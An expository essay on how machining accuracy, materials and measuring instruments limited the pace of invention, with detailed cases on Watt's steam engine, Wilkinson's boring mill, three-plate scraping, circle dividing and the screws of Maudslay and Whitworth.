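# Manufacturing precision, materials and instruments as limits on the pace of invention

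## What it means for an invention to wait on tools or materials

Inventors have often understood how a device should work before anyone could make it. They lacked a machine that could cut metal accurately enough, an alloy that stays strong when hot, a good vacuum pump, or an instrument precise enough to check the finished part. James Watt's improved steam engine needed a large, truly round cylinder, and Charles Babbage's mechanical calculators needed thousands of closely similar parts. What is missing when an idea is right but nobody can build it? Could a better designer, whether a cleverer engineer or an AI far more intelligent than any engineer, have done without it?

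An invention waits on tools or materials only where a workable design exists, or could have existed, and nobody can carry it out. In the first century Hero of Alexandria described a small device that spins on jets of steam, but his design could not have driven a pump even if well made. Jason Crawford, who writes on the history of technology, therefore rejects the claim, sometimes made, that the ancients had the steam engine and neglected to use it. In *Epistemic standards for “Why did it take so long to invent X?”*, an essay on his blog, The Roots of Progress, he cites an estimate that Watt's engine produced a quarter of a million times more torque, or turning force, than Hero's.

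### One shaft in one hole

Suppose a steel shaft has to turn inside a bored hole. The designer wants a hole 20.01 millimetres across and a shaft 19.95 millimetres across, which leaves a gap of 0.06 millimetres. The shaft seizes if the gap is below 0.04 millimetres and rattles if it is above 0.08 millimetres.

*Accuracy* is how close a made part comes to the intended size or shape. A shaft that measures 19.951 millimetres misses its intended size by a thousandth of a millimetre. A shaft can also have the right width at one end but taper toward the other, or be slightly oval, and someone who measures it at only one spot will miss the fault.

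*Repeatability* is how closely many copies of a part agree with one another. If a lathe turns out a hundred shafts within a thousandth of 19.900 when the target is 19.95, the shafts are highly repeatable but 0.05 too thin, and the machinist can correct the error by resetting the cutter once. If the shafts are instead scattered between 19.85 and 20.05, their average may be exactly right, but resetting the cutter will not help because the machine cuts each shaft slightly differently.

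*Tolerance* is the error a design allows in a part before the machine stops working properly. In the example, the gap can vary by 0.04 millimetres in total, shared between the two parts, so the designer might allow each part an error of 0.01 either way. The largest permitted hole (20.02) around the smallest permitted shaft (19.94) then leaves a gap of 0.08, the largest that works, and the smallest hole (20.00) around the largest shaft (19.96) leaves 0.04, the smallest that works. Tolerance is a property of the design, whereas accuracy and repeatability describe what a workshop can do, so a designer can sometimes make up for a poor workshop with a design that allows larger errors.

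*Interchangeability* is the property that any copy of a part fits any copy of the machine without hand fitting. For a hole of width H and a shaft of width S, it requires

0.04 ≤ H − S ≤ 0.08

for every hole and every shaft in the batch. It follows that the spread of the hole sizes plus the spread of the shaft sizes cannot exceed 0.04 millimetres. A single machine needs far less. A skilled fitter can file one shaft until it turns freely in its own hole, and both parts may then be half a millimetre from the drawing without doing any harm. Hand fitting stands in for accuracy in this way, at a price in labour and with the drawback that a spare shaft will not fit.

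Closer tolerances cost more, and they are harder to achieve on large parts. The international standard ISO 286 sorts tolerances into numbered grades. In one coarse grade, IT14, a 10-millimetre part may vary by 0.36 millimetres and a 100-millimetre part by 0.87. The larger part is ten times the size, but its permitted variation is less than two and a half times as great, so the same grade requires proportionally finer work on it.

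In everyday speech, "precision" covers several ideas that specialists in measurement distinguish. The draft of ISO's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026) has separate entries for accuracy, trueness, precision, repeatability and reproducibility. These specialists apply the words to readings, while machinists apply them to parts. Historians use such terms more loosely. *Bottom-Up or Top-Down*, an essay on the origins of the industrial revolution, credits workmen who could build to "low tolerance", meaning with small errors.

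Machine tools, gauges and measuring instruments help a workshop hold a tolerance. A *machine tool*, such as a lathe, planer or boring mill, is a powered machine that shapes material by guiding a cutter or abrasive. Because the machine constrains the path of the cut, the shape of the part depends less on a steady hand. A *gauge* is a reference piece for checking a part's size or shape. A worker could check the shaft with two hardened rings, one that must slip over it and a slightly smaller one that must not. With these rings, the worker can decide whether to accept the shaft but cannot learn its size. A *measuring instrument* gives the size as a number, so the worker can work out how much material still has to come off. Without a gauge or instrument fine enough to detect an error of 0.01 millimetres, a workshop cannot reliably keep its errors below that, however good its lathe.

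Materials can limit an invention even when machining is precise enough. A shaft that is too soft will wear or bend however well it is cut, because better machining does not make the metal stronger.

### Three senses of "could not be made"

People use the phrase "it could not be made at the time" for situations that have little in common. In the simplest, no known process could produce the thing at any price. An aeroplane, for example, needs an engine with a lot of power for its weight. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), which discusses a survey of inventions by the writer Brian Potter, dates such engines to about 1880. If that date is right, nobody could have bought one in 1820.

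In a second sense, an invention waits on a process that exists but costs too much or runs too slowly. The Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* gives the example of the skyscraper, which builders could put up only once steel girders were cheap.

In the third sense, the means to make an invention already exist, but nobody has organised them. John Kay's flying shuttle of 1733 sped up weaving, a trade then thousands of years old. The economic historian Anton Howes, quoted in Crawford's (2019) essay on why the bicycle came so late, notes that Kay added only some wood and some string to the loom. Kay needed no new tools or materials, and no science. Other inventions in this class may lack a backer, a workshop or an introduction between the person with the idea and the person with the skill.

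Crawford would merge the first two senses because, in his view, inventing something means inventing a practical version of it, and a device that is too weak, expensive or unreliable to use is only a prototype. He has a good point about what changes history, but the two senses should be kept separate when asking what a better designer could have done without. A government at war can pay ten times the market price for a part that a known process makes slowly, but money won't buy the part if no process can make it. Where the means existed and nobody combined them, a better designer might have removed the whole delay by having the idea sooner. The distinction also matters in disputed cases. The Roots of Progress describes Babbage's computer as beyond the technology of its day, and supporting that claim would require evidence that money and management were not what held it back.

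### The test for a binding limit

An invention that has to wait usually lacks several things at once, and some matter more than others. Development economists face the same difficulty with poor countries, which may lack roads, schools, credit and sound courts. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) sets out a decision tree for finding the "binding constraints" on a country's growth. In *Diagnostics Before Prescription*, Rodrik reasons that constraints do not all bind equally, so a sensible adviser looks for the most serious.

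The same idea applies to inventions. A *binding limit* is the one missing thing that would have let the invention go ahead if it had been supplied and nothing else had changed.

An invention waits on a tool or material if supplying that one thing would be enough for the invention to go ahead. Suppose a machine requires an accurate cylinder, a strong alloy and a willing buyer, and the inventor has the last two. The cylinder is then the binding limit. If the alloy is missing too, both are still necessary, but supplying only one of them would not make the machine possible. Histories that name a single missing part often establish only that the part was necessary.

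The bicycle shows how hard it can be to identify what an invention was waiting for. It may have been light chains, hollow steel tubes, rubber tyres, better roads or customers with money to spare. But the first two-wheeler, which Karl von Drais built in 1817, was a wooden machine that the rider pushed along with his feet. For centuries before him, inventors had been trying to build four-wheeled carriages, and if they had had good chains in 1700, they would probably have used them on another carriage. Crawford says he finds it hard to separate the advances in design that new materials made possible from those that were simply new ideas.

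It is hard to test whether an invention was waiting on a tool or material, because nobody can rerun history with one thing changed. Even imagining a single change is difficult, since it implies others. A boring mill in 1700 implies people who could build it, iron to build it from and customers for other bored work. Small parts are also easy to overlook. Crawford had described Drais's machine as wood and iron, both ancient materials, until the writer Nick Szabo pointed out that it reportedly ran on brass ball bearings, which were much newer and may have been essential.

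Timing is weaker evidence than it seems of whether an invention was waiting on a tool or material. People need time to hear of a new material, find money and work through failures, so a gap between the arrival of a tool and the invention does not prove that the tool was unimportant. The Roots of Progress describes a delay of a decade or more as unsurprising even in good conditions, and two or three decades as unsurprising when the enabling step is a scientific discovery. A historian who can also cite markets, taboos and the number of inventors at work can explain nearly any delay. One reader of The Roots of Progress objected that this made its model seem impossible to falsify. The objection is strong against explanations made up after the fact, but weaker against a claim about one specific part, because people may have tried to manage without that part and left a record of what happened.

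Crawford's standard of proof relies on such records. To show that an invention had to wait for a particular technology, he looks for strong demand, several earlier attempts (some of them working), a measurable shortfall in those attempts, and a new technology that removed it. The electronic computer meets this standard well. The Harvard Mark I, which calculated with electrically driven mechanical switches, worked and drew press attention. ENIAC, completed in 1945 with more than 17,000 electron tubes, multiplied over 2,000 times faster. Crawford concludes that the computer could not have come before the amplifying tube of 1907. He is less sure that it had to wait for the more reliable tubes of later decades, because he knows of no failed attempt to build a computer with the earlier tubes. He allows that after 1907 perhaps only an insight was missing. If so, the lack of a suitable tube held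 the computer back until 1907, but does not explain the delay of almost forty years that followed.

Failed attempts are limited evidence that an invention had to wait for better tools or materials. They show that the designs people tried did not work with what was available, but a better designer might have succeeded with a design that nobody tried.

### Waiting, building the tool, or changing the design

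An inventor held up by a missing tool or material can wait for someone else to supply it. Waiting sometimes helps. According to the Stanford University News Service, the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg observed that complementary technologies can suddenly revive an old idea, as fax and voice mail did for the century-old telephone. But an older, competing technology may improve in the meantime, and Rosenberg noted that such improvements frequently led people to postpone the newer one.

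The inventor can also try to invent the missing tool, but building it depends on other people's skills. *Bottom-Up or Top-Down* describes a deep complementarity between the few inventors and the many skilled workmen who could build their inventions precisely and fill in what the designs left out. The missing tool may also require another tool that doesn't exist yet. A *tool chain* is a series of tools, materials and instruments in which each is needed to make the next. Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree* describes an attempt to chart such dependencies among more than 1,550 technologies as a directed acyclic graph, a diagram in which arrows run from earlier technologies to later ones and never circle back.

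The last course is a *workaround*, a change of design, material or principle that removes the need for the missing tool or material. Early bicycle makers had many available, such as building frames of wood, rimming the wheels with metal, and using belts, treadles or levers in place of chains. Around 1870, with the pedals still fixed directly to the front wheel, makers obtained more speed by enlarging that wheel until the rider sat high above the road. The high-wheeler worked and sold, but it threw riders over the handlebars when they stopped suddenly. Separating the pedals from the wheel removed the need for such a large one, and the first commercially successful bicycle with a crank and chain came in 1885. Crawford thinks it plausible that no belt or lever could have replaced the chain at a price people would pay. A workaround can get a machine running years early, but the machine may be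 slower, more expensive or more dangerous than it would be with the missing part.

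## Accuracy in one large part and the steam engine

The steam engine that Watt set out to improve already contained a workaround for bad machining. Thomas Newcomen had introduced the engine in 1712, and mine owners used it to pump out water. The pump rods hung from one end of a heavy rocking beam, and a piston hung from the other end inside an upright, open-topped cylinder. As the weight of the rods pulled the piston up, steam from a boiler filled the space beneath it. A valve then shut off the steam, and a jet of cold water sprayed into the cylinder. Steam shrinks to less than a thousandth of its volume when it condenses, so the spray left a partial vacuum under the piston. Atmospheric pressure then pushed the piston down and raised the pump rods.

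Air leaking past the piston would have spoiled the vacuum, because air does not condense. To keep air out, a small stream of water maintained a pool on top of the piston, which filled any gap around the edge. Water is some 800 times as dense as air, so the same pressure drives it through a gap much more slowly. The little that leaked through took up hardly any room, and the space below already received a spray of cold water at every stroke. This seal let builders use cylinders that were plainly out of shape. According to Grace's Guide's *Early Boring Mills*, some makers never bored their cylinders and finished the inside by hand.

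### Why Watt could not use the water seal

The cold spray chilled the cylinder as well as the steam. At the next stroke, much of the fresh steam condensed on the cold metal and only reheated it. Watt, an instrument maker in Glasgow, repaired a model of Newcomen's engine in 1763, and in 1765 he thought of a way to avoid the waste. He would let the steam rush into a separate vessel, the condenser, which could stay cold while the cylinder stayed hot, and condense there.

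Watt could not use a pool of water to seal the piston in a hot cylinder. In *The Life of James Watt*, Muirhead prints a draft of the patent specification that Watt's friend William Small, a Birmingham physician, sent him in February 1769. In the draft, Watt was to heat the cylinder until it was at least as hot as the steam, and to let nothing colder than the steam touch it while the engine ran. The last clause therefore had him seal the piston with oiled paper or pasteboard, oil, animal fat, mercury or melted metal "instead of water". The specification he enrolled in April differed only slightly.

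Hot water would not have solved the problem, because any that leaked past the piston would have boiled when the condenser lowered the pressure below it, and the vapour would have weakened the vacuum. Watt feared the same effect in one of his condensers, where warm water could collect at the bottom and boil as the pressure fell. He also used steam instead of air to push the piston down, so a leak wasted fuel as well as power.

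Watt's trials in 1769 show how much depended on the cylinder. In March he tested a small engine whose cast-iron cylinder was nearly an eighth of an inch wider at one end than at the other. It leaked more than the tin cylinder he had used before, but he kept whale oil circulating around the piston, and the engine lifted 704 pounds when the total pressure on the piston was about 740. A larger engine at Kinneil, on the Firth of Forth, did worse that September. Its cylinder was the best the Carron ironworks could produce, but it was oval in one part. Muirhead leaves open whether the fault lay in the mould, the boring tool or some knock during assembly. Both the steam and the oil meant to hold it in escaped past the piston. Watt proposed to hammer the cylinder from outside over a truly round block of wood, and to make later ones of copper, which would be easier to correct this way.

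### Two boring mills

The best boring mill in Britain at the time was the one the engineer John Smeaton designed for Carron in 1769. A waterwheel turned a long bar with a cutting head at its far end, and workmen used a chain and windlass to draw the cylinder over the head on a trolley. The bar had only a loose support at the driven end. Science Museum Group's *Working model of Smeaton's boring mill, 1770* explains that the heavy head therefore cut mainly along the bottom of the cylinder, guided only by the casting. Workmen bored each cylinder four times, giving it a quarter turn between cuts, which spread the error around without removing it. Grace's Guide adds that a small counterbalanced carriage inside the cylinder took the weight of the head. But the carriage ran on the rough casting, so it rose and fell with every bump the cutters were supposed to remove.

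John Wilkinson, an ironmaster at Bersham in north Wales, built a different kind of mill in about 1775. Its bar ran through the cylinder and turned in bearings beyond both ends. The cutting head fitted closely around the bar and turned with it, while the cylinder stayed still. A toothed rack moved the head along the bar.

With this arrangement the casting no longer guided the cut. At each point along the cylinder, the cutter's tip stayed at a fixed distance from the line the bar turned around, so it cut a circle even where the casting was oval. A slightly bent bar would make the bore wider in some places, and a sagging bar would make its centre line curve, but each cross-section would still be nearly round. Grace's Guide lists other faults of horizontal mills: metal chips collected at the bottom, and a heavy cylinder clamped on its side could change shape when workmen stood it upright.

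Popular accounts often confuse this mill with the gun-boring method that Wilkinson patented in 1774. History of Information, for example, cites patent 1063, "A New Method of Casting and Boring Iron Guns or Cannon", and then describes the bar supported at each end as if it were the same machine. In the gun method, the casting turned and the boring tool did not. A cannon is also closed at the breech, so no bar can pass through it to a second bearing. Wilkinson's experience with guns may well have helped him, but the patent does not show when he built the cylinder mill.

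### How much steam could get past

Two letters describe how accurate the new cylinders were, and later writers have tended to conflate them. In 1776 Matthew Boulton, a Birmingham manufacturer and by then Watt's partner, wrote that a 50-inch cylinder from Wilkinson "does not err the thickness of an old shilling in any part". Watt wrote to Smeaton about a 72-inch cylinder, promising that its worst error would not exceed the thickness of a thin sixpence. Boulton's letter is the better evidence because it describes a cylinder he had already installed, though he had a commercial interest in praising it.

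To illustrate the older standard of work, writers usually quote Watt's remark about an 18-inch cylinder whose longest diameter exceeded its shortest by three-eighths of an inch at the worst place. Some present the remark as a complaint, while Wonders of World Engineering gives the same figure with the word "only" before it and presents the remark as an expression of delight.

Suppose that a round piston just fits the shortest diameter of an oval cylinder. Call that diameter D, and let the longest diameter be D + d. The oval has an area of πD(D + d)/4 and the piston has an area of πD²/4, so

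gap ÷ piston area = (πD(D + d)/4 − πD²/4) ÷ (πD²/4) = d/D

The opening in the 18-inch cylinder is 0.375/18, or about 2%, of the piston's area. That is 5.3 square inches, in two crescents each three-sixteenths of an inch across at the widest point. For Boulton's cylinder, if a shilling was 0.05 inches thick, the opening is 0.05/50, or 0.1%. Boulton gave no thickness, later writers differ over it, and old silver coins were often worn. He may also have meant an error in the radius. But even a gap one shilling wide all the way around the piston would be 0.4% of its area, a fifth of the figure for the older cylinder.

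Even a gap of 2% of the piston's area can leak a lot of steam, because steam moves much faster than the piston. Steam at atmospheric pressure flows into a vacuum at very roughly 250 metres a second, based on the volume it filled above the piston. If the piston moves at one metre a second and nothing plugs the gap, a 2% gap leaks about five times as much steam as the piston uses, and a 0.1% gap leaks about a quarter of the amount the piston uses.

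Wilkinson's cylinders therefore still needed packing, usually hemp and tallow in a groove around the piston. Because the piston does not turn, soft packing can fill an oval gap if the oval is the same all the way up. It works much less well in a bore that changes shape along the stroke, since packing that fits the narrow part will be loose in the wide part. So the engine needed an accurate shape much more than an accurate size. If a 50-inch cylinder came out a fifth of an inch too wide but straight and round, the builder could make a piston to suit it.

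### What held Watt up between 1765 and 1776

An accurate cylinder bore could be critical to Watt's engine without being the main thing holding it back. Histories often treat Wilkinson's mill as the advance Watt had been waiting for. Science Museum Group's *Cast iron boring bar and boring head*, the catalogue entry for a bar allegedly from Bersham, ties the success of Boulton and Watt "entirely" to keeping steam from leaking past the piston, and calls an accurate bore critical to that.

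An accurate cylinder would certainly have helped in 1769. The Kinneil trial was inconclusive chiefly because the cylinder was uneven, and the resulting doubt made it harder to raise money. Soon afterwards Watt urged his backer, John Roebuck, to accept even a hard bargain with Boulton, partly because the engine's success was "yet far from being verified". A clear success at Kinneil would have put Watt and Roebuck in a better position.

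It would not have given Watt a finished engine, though, because he was still redesigning the condenser, and after the trial he drew up a new version of it with two sets of eight pipes. The engine leaked, but Watt thought, without being certain, that it would probably use no more than half the steam of an ordinary engine even if he could not make the piston any tighter. If he was right, a mine that paid heavily for coal might have wanted the engine as it was.

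Money and management also held him back. Roebuck owned two-thirds of the patent, and early in 1769 he offered Boulton a share covering only three English counties. Boulton refused. He wanted to build a factory beside his own works at Soho, near Birmingham, train skilled workmen there, and give them better tools than anyone would buy to make a single engine. He expected to make engines 20 per cent more cheaply and far more accurately, but said it would be worth his while only if he could supply "all the world". Roebuck's share passed to Boulton only after Roebuck became insolvent.

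Meanwhile Watt spent much of his time on other work. The *Publisher's Note* to a microfilm edition of his papers lists many notebooks of surveys from 1770 to 1774, for the Monkland, Strathmore, Crinan and Caledonian canals and for harbours, rivers and bridges. It lists at least 30 items on canals alone. The notebooks do not show how much time he would otherwise have spent on the engine, but the lack of a boring mill is unlikely to explain the whole delay in those years.

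The Kinneil engine's performance at Soho is the best evidence against the cylinder as the sole cause. Boulton had the engine shipped there, and by November 1774 it was running better than it ever had. Smiles, in *Lives of Boulton and Watt*, credits the greater skill of the workmen who put it together. Boulton recorded that the cylinder was of solid tin and had come from Scotland with the other parts. Watt told his father that the engine worked much better than any other yet made. Better workmen and someone to pay them had been enough to achieve this without one of Wilkinson's cylinders, so the lack of an accurate boring mill cannot have been the binding limit for an engine of this size.

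In the spring of 1775 Boulton replaced the tin cylinder with an 18-inch iron one that Wilkinson had cast and bored. He made other improvements at the same time, and Smiles reports only that the results were very satisfactory, so nobody can now separate the effect of the better bore from that of the other changes.

The patent caused a further delay. It ran for fourteen years from 1769, and six of those years passed before there was an engine fit to sell. Boulton hesitated to pay for a factory when rivals might be free to copy the engine before he had recovered his money. Watt asked Parliament for an extension, and mine owners, who wanted to use the engine freely, opposed him. In his printed case for members of the House of Commons, he argued that he could not make the engines profitably without spending large sums on mills, materials and tools. Watt had an interest in stressing the expense,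 but Boulton had made the same point privately six years earlier. Parliament passed the extension in 1775, which gave Boulton a reason to invest in making more engines.

By then an accurate cylinder mattered more, because customers wanted large engines. Smiles records that Boulton asked Watt to have Wilkinson cast and bore a dozen cylinders between 12 and 50 inches across. Watt had once thought that tin would make the best and cheapest cylinders, but Roebuck was surprised that the Soho engine worked at all with such slight materials, and a 50-inch tin cylinder would have been much riskier to sell. Hammering an iron cylinder into shape was also impractical, because cast iron cracks. The cylinder was therefore probably the binding limit on selling large engines in quantity once Boulton had supplied the money and the workmen. The evidence is not conclusive, because Boulton and Watt did not first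 try to sell large engines with cylinders from a mill like Smeaton's. By March 1776 Watt had a different complaint. He told Boulton that the worst thing about one engine was "the needless condensation", according to the Science Museum Group's *Letter from James Watt of Broseley to Mr. Boulton*.

Wilkinson's mill used a waterwheel, bearings, a rack and a stout bar, all of which ironmasters already knew how to make. In 1734 the Coalbrookdale ironworks had ordered a 12-foot wrought-iron boring bar, to be "as true as may be". Grace's Guide infers from this wording that the cutting head moved along the bar. If so, part of Wilkinson's idea was about forty years old when he used it. He may have needed a straighter and stiffer bar than earlier smiths could supply. But the step that made the most difference was supporting the bar at both ends, and somebody could probably have thought of that before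 Watt needed it, since it required no new material or scientific discovery.

Such a mill was hard to get working well. Boulton and Watt first tried out a large boring mill of their own in December 1796, more than twenty years after Wilkinson's, and it vibrated badly. Over the next three years their engineers changed the gears, replaced some of them with belts and ordered a larger bar. They put the improved mill to work in October 1799, and it took 27.5 days to bore its first cylinder, which was 64 inches across.

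## How accurate tools are made with less accurate ones

Wilkinson's boring mill cut a cylinder rounder than the rough casting, but the mill needed a straight bar and round bearings, which somebody had to make with cruder tools. Accuracy rose from one generation of tools to the next because some methods produce a part more accurate than any tool used on it. Without such methods, each tool would take its accuracy from the tool that made it, and accuracy could only decline.

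### Why copying makes errors grow

Halsey's *Methods of Machine Shop Work* (1914), a textbook based on his lectures at Columbia University, describes how errors build up when machine tools make parts for other machine tools. To space the teeth of a gear, a machinist mounts the blank on a dividing head, in which a screw turns a toothed wheel and a plate with a ring of holes sets how far the screw turns between cuts. All three parts have small errors, and at some tooth the largest of them will add together. The finished gears are then used in a lathe to connect the turning workpiece to the lead screw, a long screw that drives the cutter along. Any screw cut on this lathe combines the errors of the gears with those of the lead screw. If the shop puts the new screw into another dividing head, the next gears will be even less accurate.

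If each generation of tools adds an error of up to e, the total error after n generations can reach n × e. Random errors partly cancel, but their typical total still grows in proportion to √n. Cutting also adds errors, because a bar springs away from the tool and a gear blank swells where the cutter heats it. Even a bar turned on an excellent lathe has high and low spots, which show as soon as a grinding wheel touches it.

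Halsey's remedy is a class of methods whose accuracy does not depend on how accurate earlier similar work was. The worker compares imperfect parts with one another to reveal their errors, then removes a little metal where an error shows. The cutting tool can be crude as long as each stroke removes less metal than the remaining error.

### Three plates that correct one another

The best-known of these methods produces a flat surface. The worker spreads a thin layer of red lead or Prussian blue on one iron plate and rubs a second plate against it. The colour marks the high spots on the second plate, and the worker shaves them down with a hand scraper. After many repetitions the two plates touch all over, but they may not be flat, because a bulge on one can fill a hollow in the other.

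A third plate removes the doubt. Let a, b and c be the heights of the three plates' middles above their edges, with a hollow counting as negative. Two plates fit face to face when their heights add up to zero, so if every pair fits,

a + b = 0, b + c = 0 and a + c = 0.

The first two equations give a = c. Putting that into the third gives 2a = 0, so all three plates are flat.

Suppose that plates A and B fit, but A is 6 thousandths of an inch high in the middle and B is 6 thousandths low. The worker scrapes only C to fit A, so C also ends up 6 thousandths low. B and C now touch only around their edges, and the gap between their middles is 12 thousandths, twice the error in either plate. The worker scrapes down the edges of both, taking as nearly equal amounts from each as possible. If the amounts were exactly equal, both plates would be flat. If they are slightly unequal, B might finish 1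 thousandth low and C 1 thousandth high. The worker then scrapes A to fit C, which leaves A and B both 1 thousandth low, and compares those two. After each round, the only error left comes from scraping the two plates unequally. Halsey describes the work as slow and tedious, but says that an intelligent worker needs comparatively few rounds before no further error can be found.

The usual proof is incomplete. CircuitousRoot, a website with a detailed guide to scraping, calls it an oversimplification and refers readers to Wayne Moore's *The Foundations of Mechanical Accuracy* (1970). The proof can fail, for example, if three square plates each have one pair of opposite corners high and the other pair low by the same amount. Turning a plate face down swaps its left and right, so its high corners land on the low corners of the plate below. Every pair fits, though all three plates are twisted.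 If the worker gives the upper plate a quarter turn, high corners meet high corners and the plates rock. The worker therefore has to compare the plates in more than one orientation.

The method also needs plates stiff enough to keep their shape. Halsey specifies three feet on each, because a plate with four would bend differently on every uneven bench. But the method requires no accurate machine, and he thought a worker with a scraper and a pot of paint could do it just as well in the wilderness. The same reasoning can be used to make right angles. Two squares side by side on a straight edge fit together when their angles add up to 180 degrees. If every pair among three squares fits, each angle must be 90 degrees.

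### Dividing a circle

The angles around a point always add up to 360 degrees, so anyone dividing a circle has an exact total to check against. Suppose a maker steps a pair of dividers around a circle 36 times and overshoots the starting mark by 0.036 inches. Each step was about a thousandth of an inch too long. An error that small is hard to see in a single step, but going all the way around multiplies it by 36.

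The same total can check marks that already exist. The maker fixes two pointers at some angle θ, which need not be known, and measures how much each of the n divisions differs from it. If the differences are d₁, d₂ and so on up to dₙ, then

nθ + (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) = 360°,

which gives θ, and with it the true size of every division. Lengths offer no such check, because a line has no natural total. A maker can divide a bar into equal parts, but must compare it with somebody's standard to know how long an inch is.

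Dividing circles this way took so long that every accurate scale was expensive. In the later eighteenth century Jesse Ramsden, a London instrument maker, built a dividing engine that let him do the slow work of division only once. A screw turned a large toothed wheel in small, equal steps, much as in Halsey's dividing head, and a cutter marked a line at each step on a scale fixed to the wheel. Errors in the wheel passed to every scale, but each scale was copied directly from a carefully made original.

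Ramsden's engine made small sextants practical. A navigator uses a sextant to measure the angle between the sun and the horizon, or between the moon and a star. If a mark on a scale of radius r is out of place by a distance e, the scale is wrong by an angle of e/r, and the sextant's moving mirror doubles that to 2e/r. To read within one minute of arc, a sixtieth of a degree, a sextant with an 18-inch radius needs its marks within about 0.0026 inches of their correct positions, and one with a 6-inch radius needs them within about 0.0009 inches. Makers who divided scales by hand could make up for their errors with a large frame, but it was awkward to hold steady on a moving deck.

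An error of one minute of arc in the sun's height puts a ship's position off by about one nautical mile. When a navigator works out longitude from the angle between the moon and a star, the same error puts the position off by about 27 nautical miles near the equator, because the earth turns about 27 times as fast as the moon moves against the stars.

### Making a screw without a better screw

Metalworkers needed accurate screws to move cutters and to measure lengths, but they could not cut one on a lathe without already having a good lead screw. Henry Maudslay, a London engineer who worked for the lock maker Joseph Bramah before opening his own shop, found a way around this. A 1916 chapter reprinted in Today in Science History's *Henry Maudslay* describes how he pressed a hardened knife at an angle into a revolving cylinder of wood, tin or another soft material. The slanting blade drove itself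 along the cylinder and left a spiral groove, which a second tool deepened into a thread. If the cylinder has diameter D and the knife leans at an angle θ from square, the distance between neighbouring threads is

pitch = πD tan θ.

Maudslay made hundreds of screws this way, and they reportedly matched one another very closely. Their agreement is evidence of repeatability more than accuracy. For ten threads to the inch on a one-inch cylinder, the knife must lean by 1.8 degrees, and an error of a sixtieth of a degree changes the pitch by almost 1%. He set the knife with a graduated wheel and a fine adjusting screw, which depended on earlier makers' skill in dividing circles. He chose the best of the screws to guide his first screw-cutting lathe, in about 1797. By 1800 he had a lathe with one lead screw and 28 interchangeable gears. Changing the gears altered how far the cutter travelled for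 each turn of the work, so he could cut many different pitches.

A long nut can average out some of the errors in a screw. Maudslay made a five-foot screw with fifty threads to the inch, for dividing the scales of astronomical instruments, and fitted it with a twelve-inch nut that gripped 600 threads at once. If the nut bears evenly on N threads whose errors are independent, its error is smaller than theirs by a factor of about √N, or about 24 for 600 threads. A long nut also evens out what workmen called "drunkenness", a thread that advances too fast in one part of every turn and too slowly in another. A maker can reduce the errors further by coating such a nut with fine abrasive and running it up and down the screw to wear down the high places.

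Averaging cannot correct a screw whose pitch is uniformly too long, because the nut moves too far on every turn. The maker has to find that error by comparing the nut's travel with a standard length.

### The accuracy claimed for Maudslay and Whitworth

A slide rest holds a lathe's cutting tool on a guided slide so that the turner does not have to steady it by hand. *Henry Maudslay & the Pioneers of the Machine Age* (Cantrell and Cookson, 2002) traces forms of it to the fifteenth century and to Dutch gun-boring mills that Maudslay probably saw as a boy at Woolwich Arsenal. Popular accounts credit Maudslay with inventing the slide rest, but his contribution was to build it accurately in metal and use it throughout his works.

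Maudslay also kept a bench micrometer, which measured a part by closing two steel jaws on it with a fine screw. His workmen called it the Lord Chancellor because it settled disputes over size. The screw had a hundred threads to the inch and the dial had a hundred divisions, so each division represented a ten-thousandth of an inch. James Nasmyth, an engineer who worked for Maudslay, claimed only that it could show differences such as a thousandth of an inch. Science Museum Group's *Whitworth Measuring Machine* gives the micrometer's accuracy as six thousandths, sixty times its smallest division. That figure is hard to reconcile with a 1918 test by the National Physical Laboratory, cited by Cantrell and Cookson. The laboratory found minute errors over short lengths, because the frame was slightly springy, but considered the accuracy extraordinary for the instrument's date.

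Joseph Whitworth joined Maudslay's shop in 1825, later worked for Joseph Clement while Clement's workshop was building Babbage's calculating machine, and set up as a toolmaker in Manchester in 1833. According to an 1888 obituary reprinted in Grace's Guide's *Joseph Whitworth*, when Whitworth's career began, a good workman did well to make a shaft accurate to a thirty-second of an inch, about the smallest difference he could see on a rule. Whitworth had his men judge size by touch instead, using the fit of standard plugs and rings. The obituary claims that even a child can feel which of two plugs is looser in a hole when they differ by a five-thousandth of an inch.

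He needed a measuring machine to make those gauges, and the machine depended on his flat surfaces. It held a bar between two parallel faces, one of which moved on a screw with twenty threads to the inch. A wheel on the screw had 500 divisions. Turning it by one division moved the face a ten-thousandth of an inch, which was enough to change whether the bar was held or fell. Broadhurst's *Archive* article for the Institution of Mechanical Engineers dates a machine of this accuracy to within two years of the Manchester shop's opening.

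The more famous claim is that a machine Whitworth exhibited in 1851 could measure a millionth of an inch. In 1859 he showed the institution that it could detect a one-inch steel bar lengthening when somebody touched it. Steel expands by about 12 millionths of its length for each degree Celsius, so a finger could easily have lengthened the bar by several millionths of an inch. The demonstration is good evidence that the machine could detect tiny changes, but it does not show that Whitworth knew the length of any bar to a millionth of an inch, which would have required a standard of that accuracy and a temperature steady to within a tenth of a degree.

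Whitworth may not have been the first to use three plates. He announced the method to the British Association in 1840, and Halsey dates the birth of precision work to that paper. But Nasmyth wrote in 1883 that Maudslay's men had used plates made in threes every day, and that the technique was "a very old mechanical 'dodge'". Nasmyth may have had a grudge against Whitworth, and he was writing more than fifty years after he joined the shop. Cantrell and Cookson think it likely that Maudslay understood the importance of flat surfaces and set Whitworth the problem, but that Whitworth's plates were much better. Whitworth's own improvement was to scrape the plates instead of grinding them together. Broadhurst explains that loose abrasive could spread one plate's error to the other, whereas a scraper removes metal only where the worker chooses.

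### How much of the order was necessary

CircuitousRoot even claims that technology would have stopped progressing in the 1830s without the method in Whitworth's paper, and Halsey held that no precision work of any kind was possible before that method. Ramsden's scales and the mirrors of eighteenth-century telescopes are evidence against Halsey's claim.

Opticians made a mirror by rubbing one metal disc against another with abrasive between them, turning the discs and varying the direction of the strokes. Two curved surfaces can slide over each other in every direction and stay in contact only if both are parts of a sphere, so the rubbing wore away any part that did not fit that shape. Whitworth gave up this process for making flat plates because it left one plate hollow and the other bulging, but telescope makers needed a hollow surface for their mirrors.

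William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781 with a mirror he had polished himself, a little over six inches across and with a focal length of seven feet. The planet looks only about four seconds of arc wide, yet he could tell that it was not a star. Any part of the mirror tilted by one second would have sent its light two seconds off, half the planet's width. Across a patch three centimetres wide, that tilt is a height difference of about 0.00015 millimetres, or roughly a quarter of a wavelength of visible light. Most of the mirror was therefore probably accurate to a fraction of a wavelength, half a century before Whitworth opened his workshop.

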